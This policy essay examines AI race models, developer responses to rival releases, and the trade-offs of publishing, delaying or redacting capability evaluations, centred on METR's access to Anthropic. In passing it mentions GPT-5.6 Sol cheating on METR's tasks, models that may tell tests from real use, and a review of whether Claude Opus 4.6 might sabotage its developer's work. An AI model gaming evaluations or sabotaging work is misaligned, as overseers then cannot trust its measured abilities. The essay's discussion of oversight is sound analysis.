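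Suppose the leader is 0.5 ahead today, the enmity is 1, and one team will finish in six months. That team's safety depends on how far ahead it is when it finishes.

| Monthly change in the lead | Lead in six months | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.2 | 80% |
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| +0.05 | 0.8 | 20% |

Someone who saw only today's scores would estimate the same risk in all three cases. Knowing the trend raises or lowers that estimate by 30 percentage points, so a trend can be more alarming or more reassuring than a single comparison.

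The effect is more lopsided when enmity is lower. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader is completely safe if its lead stays at 0.5, so a growing lead can't make it any safer, but a closing lead would raise the risk to 60%. News about the trend can therefore increase the danger in this case but not reduce it.

Real forecasts of a gap are also uncertain. If neither developer can tell who will be ahead in six months, each has less reason to believe that skipping one precaution will win the race. This uncertainty should have a similar effect to lower decisiveness, so developers would be most tempted to cut corners when a forecast seems precise and shows a close race, even if it is wrong.

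*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines rival states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A capability trajectory might reveal in advance whether the laggard will catch up.

### Models in which rivals can respond

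In 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in which capabilities change over time. In these models, information about a rival can help a developer slow down safely.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in response to calls for AI companies to slow down until safety research caught up. In their model, each of two firms can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the best system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

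In the simplest version, the disaster rate λ is constant whenever the best system is ahead of safety research. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. From a level start, the firms can sustain a safe pace together if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

and racing can persist if

λ ≤ (1 − g)α

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain the safe pace. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. Between the limits, racing and the safe pace are both stable. Both firms prefer the safe pace, but neither can reach it by slowing down on its own.

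The size of a lead matters less here than what the leader expects its rival to do after catching up. In one example, the leader starts slightly ahead and can slow down to let its rival catch up. If the rival would then slow down too, both end up safe. If the rival would keep racing, the leader scores 0.340 on the model's scale by slowing down temporarily and 0.345 by racing at once, so it races.

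Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that rivals learn about a model only when it is released, after a fixed delay L. A firm can race in secret during that time and build a lead of (1 − g)L. When the disaster rate is between the two limits, firms can sustain the safe pace only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest tolerable delay is about seven times as long at a disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6, so firms that fear a disaster more can tolerate more secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could make restraint easier.

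In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm advances at a constant speed until it stops for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain level of technology. If the news takes too long, it's possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. A firm that stopped first would lose ground while its unaware rival carried on, and the danger would continue.

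Faster news about a rival doesn't always help. Each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If each firm also suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops, then at intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring can make waiting so attractive that neither will stop early. A further improvement makes early stopping possible again.

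The two models differ from Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* mainly in what a firm can do with information about a rival. In that paper, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use the information only to decide how many precautions to give up. The firms that Fudenberg and Koh model can also reward a rival for holding back and respond if it stops doing so. A single benchmark score can't confirm that a rival is holding back, because it doesn't show whether the rival's progress is slowing.

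A trajectory of capability scores could in principle show whether a rival has slowed down, but public scores would be a poor way to monitor this. A capability index can take months to reveal even a doubling of the whole industry's pace, and a slowdown at one company would probably be harder to detect. Outsiders could also mistake a delayed release for a slowdown, or the reverse.

### How people behave when they fall behind

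These models assume that developers calculate the consequences of every choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play a race. Participants played in pairs, each choosing safe or unsafe development in every round. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. The highest possible risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

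The two main predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% didn't choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

The researchers then explored which factors did predict unsafe choices. In a regression covering 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. When both players had just chosen safely, the odds were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. The second result is weak, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers left out first-round choices. It also disappeared or reversed after a player's own unsafe choice.

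The experiment supports the idea that people respond to a rival's behaviour as well as to the level of risk. It doesn't show whether secrecy would make them safer, since everyone could see how the race was going. The setbacks also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas in the race models a disaster harms everyone.

### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Its published scores were close to those of OpenAI's o1. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value in a day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that his company would "pull up some releases".

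The test results alone don't explain why the market reacted when it did. R1's scores had been public for a week, and DeepSeek had shown strong results from an early version in November. It had also published its low estimate of training costs in December, with an earlier model. During the week after R1's release, however, DeepSeek's free app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart, which probably drew attention to scores and costs that specialists already knew about.

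Altman's statement is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to move faster. The release of its small reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had said in December that it was aiming for the end of January. Even if DeepSeek didn't change that date, it may have affected what OpenAI offered to free users or released next.

On 18 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in a memo to staff. According to press accounts, he wanted to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and he delayed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

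Google published the scores and put the model into its products on the same day, so the date of the memo can't show whether the scores or the product release worried OpenAI. Google was also gaining users before Gemini 3 came out. It reported that the Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. The memo's priorities included speed and personalisation, which most capability benchmarks don't measure. This suggests that OpenAI was mainly worried about losing users. Lost sales are a less likely explanation, since OpenAI delayed a new source of revenue.

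GPT-5.2 doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI said it had worked on the model for months, and a company can't train and test a frontier model from scratch in ten days. The memo may have led OpenAI to release the model slightly earlier or to assign more staff to the final improvements.

Neither case shows that OpenAI reduced its safety testing. The known delays in the code red affected commercial projects. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a team can gain speed only by giving up safety. A real company can also take people and computing power from other products, as long as it has other projects to delay. Pressure to release sooner could still shorten safety tests, but showing that it did would require comparing the planned and actual testing schedules.

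A better test of the effect of evaluation results would be a case where a model scores highly before anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI announced o3's scores in December 2024, about four months before it released the full model. If rivals brought forward their releases or shortened their safety tests during those months, they could not have been reacting to customers switching to o3. Rivals' dated internal plans would show whether the scores changed their decisions, if researchers could separate the effect of o3 from that of DeepSeek R1, which came out a month later.

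## Publishing, delaying or withholding evaluation results

OpenAI announced o3's scores months before it released the model, without explaining in much detail how it was trained. Any developer or outside evaluator can likewise choose separately whether to publish a score, the tasks behind it and the explanation for it. Whether publication speeds up AI development depends largely on which of these they publish.

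### Money, targets and methods

A developer can attract investment by publishing a good score without the tasks or the explanation behind it. A steep trend probably persuades investors more than a single score, because they are paying for future models. However, there is little evidence that evaluation results bring in money, because their known influence on investors comes mostly through revenue.

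Researchers can train models to do well on published tasks. The most direct evidence comes from the Chatbot Arena study, in which adding data from the site to a model's training roughly doubled its win rate on a related test. Such a gain speeds up real progress only if it carries over to other work. Keeping the tasks private only partly prevents such training, because developers can still use similar ones.

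Rivals can learn which methods work from a developer's explanation of its results. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning and most details of its training, but said that it had used reinforcement learning and that scores kept rising with more training and more time to think. DeepSeek had a similar model by November and released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI's disclosure may have helped, but DeepSeek had already published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics, so it could have been working toward such a model anyway.

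General ideas seem to spread even without a hint. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped start the team that became METR, gives the example of chain of thought in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). In this technique, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. Neither case shows how much time a rival would save with a full recipe, the kind of explanation that developers guard most closely.

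### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano wrote his essay while the team was deciding how much to publish about its tests of AI agents. He wanted the team to share tasks, results, descriptions of what the agents did well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results. The team was more cautious, and that summer it published an account of its work on GPT-4 and Claude that left out transcripts and the details of the agents.

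Christiano's argument starts from the harm people do when they underestimate AI. A developer that thinks its model is weak will spend too little to protect it from theft. Even a careful developer can fail, for example by assuming that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond largely to what AI can visibly do, so without good information they respond late. Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

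Christiano thought the harm from faster progress was smaller than the benefits of sharing, partly because the people pushing hardest to build AI already know what it can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. He also thought the leading developers were running short of chips, trained staff and money, so making more people enthusiastic would speed up progress less and less. He put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm, which he called a wild guess.

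He also argued that some of the lost time comes back. If publication draws investment into a neglected area, researchers make the easy improvements sooner, and progress is slower later than it would have been. Suppose publication brings AI forward by one day. Let r be the part of that day that comes back later, and v the value of a later day for safety work compared with a day now. The net effect, in days of present safety work, is

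rv − 1

For AI agents, Christiano guessed that r was about 0.5, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He thought v, the value of a later day relative to a present one, was about 2 for technical safety work, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study, and higher for policy. If r is 0.5 and v is 2, the gain and the loss cancel, so he was ambivalent about faster progress on agents rather than opposed to it.

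This part of the case has weakened since 2023. Christiano noted that r must average zero across all kinds of progress, and that it is naturally below zero in areas that already get heavy investment. Agents were neglected in 2023, but by October 2026 OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of them a day. If r has fallen to 0.1, a later day must be ten times as valuable as a present one for the trade to break even.

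Christiano was also relaxed about agents because he considered them a relatively safe kind of AI, built from steps that people can read and judge. He thought agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks makes that view hard to maintain. Developers now train agents on whole tasks with automatic scoring, the kind of training he had hoped agents would make less necessary.

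His claim about who learns from publication holds up better, but only for some kinds of information. Rivals can run their own tests on any model that is on sale, so an evaluator who withholds scores hides little from them but a good deal from the public. Rivals can't see another company's training records, however, so the claim supports publishing information about a developer's internal work much less strongly than it supports publishing scores.

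The essay leaves out the risk that a developer will cut its precautions when it learns that a rival is close. The race models differ on whether such news raises or lowers the danger. This matters little for AI models already on sale, since rivals will find out how capable they are anyway, so the risk comes mainly from publishing results for unreleased models.

A reader might also discount the argument because Christiano had helped set up the team whose work he was defending. He replied that he had backed the team because he already believed measurement was valuable. That is a fair answer about his motives, but it adds no evidence about the size of the benefits. His ratio of between five and ten would fall below one if he had overestimated it by more than a factor of ten, which is possible for a wild guess. Most of the benefit also depends on people acting on the information in time.

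### What lead time is worth

Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, and a forecast puts the capability that requires it four to nine months away, with every date in that range equally likely. The table shows what happens if work starts at different times. A safeguard finished early counts as zero months late.

| Work starts | Safeguard ready | Chance that the capability comes first | Average time without the safeguard |
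|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 6 | 40% | 0.4 months |
| In 1 month | Month 7 | 60% | 0.9 months |
| In 2 months | Month 8 | 80% | 1.6 months |
| In 3 months | Month 9 | 100% | 2.5 months |
| When the capability appears | 6 months later | 100% | 6 months |

Even if work starts today, there is a 40% chance that it will finish late. A planner who looked only at the midpoint of the forecast, six and a half months away, would miss this risk because the work should be done two weeks before then. For a 90% chance of finishing in time, the work would have had to start six weeks ago. Each month of delay also adds more to the average time without the safeguard than the month before. The first adds half a month, and the third adds almost a whole month.

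If a safeguard is late, a developer can hold the model back until it is ready, but hospitals, software maintainers and governments can't. If the developer uses the model internally for four months before releasing it, the capability reaches the public in eight to thirteen months. Outsiders who see the forecast today could wait two months to start preparing and still be sure of finishing in time. If they learn of the capability on release day, they go six months without protection while they prepare.

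Publishing the forecast might also make the capability arrive sooner. For example, a safeguard might be needed as soon as the capability exists, and its developers might otherwise start work on it in three months. If publication moves the whole forecast range half a month earlier but prompts them to start at once, the average time without the safeguard falls from 2.5 months to 0.6. If they ignore the forecast, the average rises to 3 months. Publication therefore reduces the average if the chance that they start at once is more than about 21%.

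The half-month figure is invented, and a capability that arrives earlier could cause harm unrelated to this safeguard. But the calculation helps identify where people disagree. Someone who thinks governments and companies ignore forecasts should be much less keen on publication than Christiano was, even if they accept everything he wrote about acceleration.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

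METR's study of Anthropic tested these arguments on information that rivals could not have collected themselves. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But in a post quoted by ETV Bharat, METR said that because most of the key evidence had been redacted, the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

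The public version includes a table listing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave a reason for the redactions besides commercial sensitivity, which was that publishing the details of what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" and so worsening the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought the trade-off was right and said the company was still assessing it.

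The roadmap argument is plausible for explanations. A rival that learned which stage of training had gained most from AI assistance would know where to put its own agents. The argument is much weaker for the growth rate, from which a rival could learn that faster progress is possible but not how to achieve it. Yet the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Some of those estimates may have been broken down in ways that pointed to particular methods, but outsiders can't tell. They also can't tell how much each of McCandlish's reasons mattered, since a company that cared only about its profits would have wanted to remove much of the same material.

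The analysis of bottlenecks is the hardest case. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted it, and a forecaster would want it more than almost anything else in the report, because it helps show whether the new pace can last. But a rival that learned, for example, that data was not about to run short could spend its money on something else. No wording can fully separate the analysis's value to forecasters from its value to rivals. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and risk evidence is a main cause of disputes between evaluators and developers.

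METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. This is another reason to want more readers, since another expert might have read the evidence differently. The public would have lost little by relying on one trustworthy reader if the evidence had been clear.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all. His call for a congressional subpoena follows a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper. Legislators don't train rival models, so the roadmap argument is a much weaker reason to withhold the full report from them than from the public. The argument still has some force because documents leak and a committee can release what it obtains. A closed briefing at which METR's researchers answered questions would reduce the risk of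 disclosure, and Anthropic could offer one without waiting for a subpoena.

### What a single outside reader can catch

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's safety reports give some idea of how well one reader with good access can check a report on the public's behalf. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and its review described what Anthropic had removed from the public version. In its May review, METR found a miscounted survey answer. It also found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research, that the survey's questions were too coarse, and that the argument left out the possibility that research could speed up substantially long before AI fully automated it.

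These were serious faults, and an outsider would have had trouble proving some of them from the published text alone. METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR notes that the report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and the survey. Counting redactions would therefore not have revealed the problem either.

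Some useful disclosures reveal no method that rivals could copy. For example, according to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic's August risk report would have been more informative if it had put the speed-up at roughly two instead of less than two.

### Duties to forecast

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must define risk tiers, which are levels of risk that call for stronger safeguards. They must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

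A signatory may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. It must explain its reasoning, assumptions and uncertainties. The full document goes to the European Commission's AI Office. The signatory publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information, so the public may never see the forecast date.

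The Code sets no standard of accuracy for these estimates. A developer could say that it expects to reach the next tier in one to five years and explain why the range is so wide, but a team that needs six months to build a safeguard couldn't plan around that answer. The AI Office could make the duty more useful by keeping each estimate, comparing it with what happened and telling the developer how its accuracy compares with that of a simple trend forecast. Because the Office would receive estimates from several developers on several kinds of risk, it would collect results faster than any one company could.

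California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, doesn't require a forecast of this kind. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law lets a developer redact trade secrets from what it publishes if it describes the redactions, justifies them where security allows and keeps the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on published frameworks and incident reports.

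Companies have made similar promises voluntarily. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, committed the company to studying how dangerous capabilities grow with scale, because many safeguards need lead time. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, planned tests with a margin of safety, to warn the company before a model reached a critical level. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for informal forecasts of whether further training would raise a model's results before the next full round of tests. All three companies have since rewritten these documents, and the freedom to do so is a weakness of any duty a company sets for itself.

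A threshold without a published forecast can leave outsiders with no warning. In METR's view, Anthropic's mid-July models might have crossed the early warning threshold, but readers didn't learn of that view until 16 weeks later. If Anthropic had said in the spring that it expected to cross the threshold between, for example, June and December, readers would have had some time to prepare, even if nobody could agree on the exact day.

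### Who could see what

Full publication and complete secrecy are not the only choices. The options below differ in who learns what, and a developer can combine them.

| Option | What the public learns | Who learns more | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Scores, tasks and explanation | Nobody | Rivals learn the methods and tasks leak into training |
| Aggregate trend | Rate of progress and its uncertainty | Nobody outside the developers | Outsiders can't check it |
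| Delayed release | Everything, but later | Nobody outside the developers | Lead time runs out |
| Confidential report | Little or nothing | A government | Only the government can prepare |
| Embedded evaluator | Conclusions and approved evidence | The evaluator | The public relies on the evaluator |

Publishing full results makes sense when a model is already on sale, because rivals could get the same results themselves. The evaluator can still withhold most of its tasks and publish a sample so that readers can judge what the test involves, as METR did with its original suite.

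An aggregate trend, for one company or several, gives planners much of what they need without describing any method. METR has already collected private evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single study of the risks from AI agents inside those companies. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies could then approve non-public evidence. A pooled capability trend would also hide which developer was ahead, and so reveal less of the information that might provoke a race. But pooling also hides a change at one company. If four developers count equally and one doubles its pace, the pooled rate rises by only 25%, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

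Delaying scores can do much more harm than delaying explanations of methods. In the worked example, holding a forecast back for three months raises the chance of a late safeguard from 40% to 100%. An explanation of methods loses its value to rivals as they catch up, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. If rivals would have found a method within six months anyway, publishing it after six months can speed them up very little. Developers could therefore set an expiry date for each redaction and release the material then unless they could justify an extension. Some extensions would be justified, because rivals may match a score without finding the same method. Even an old explanation would help forecasters check whether the evidence had supported the original conclusion.

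Governments can act on information that the public doesn't have. In 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, in their first joint evaluation. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of non-expert cybersecurity tasks but only 36% of apprentice-level ones. The institutes published these scores about four weeks after the model came out, but rivals couldn't learn from them how to train a better model.

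That arrangement depended on Anthropic agreeing to take part. A legal duty to report would also cover reluctant developers, but a confidential report helps only if the officials receiving it can interpret it and have the power to respond. They may also respond badly. A government that secretly learns a foreign rival is close behind could press its own companies to go faster, and nobody outside could object.

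Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as its own staff do.

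Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, so an evaluator trying to explain a sudden jump in capability could miss a change in architecture. According to CNA, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, although the company says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom later.

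These terms came out of difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Experts also worry about developers choosing their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that needs the developer's cooperation for its next report is still in an awkward position.

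METR's new terms are better on paper than the terms of its study. But Anthropic could still argue that a narrow redaction covers anything that might speed up a rival. The first dispute over the evidence behind a growth estimate will show whether the word "narrowly" has changed anything.
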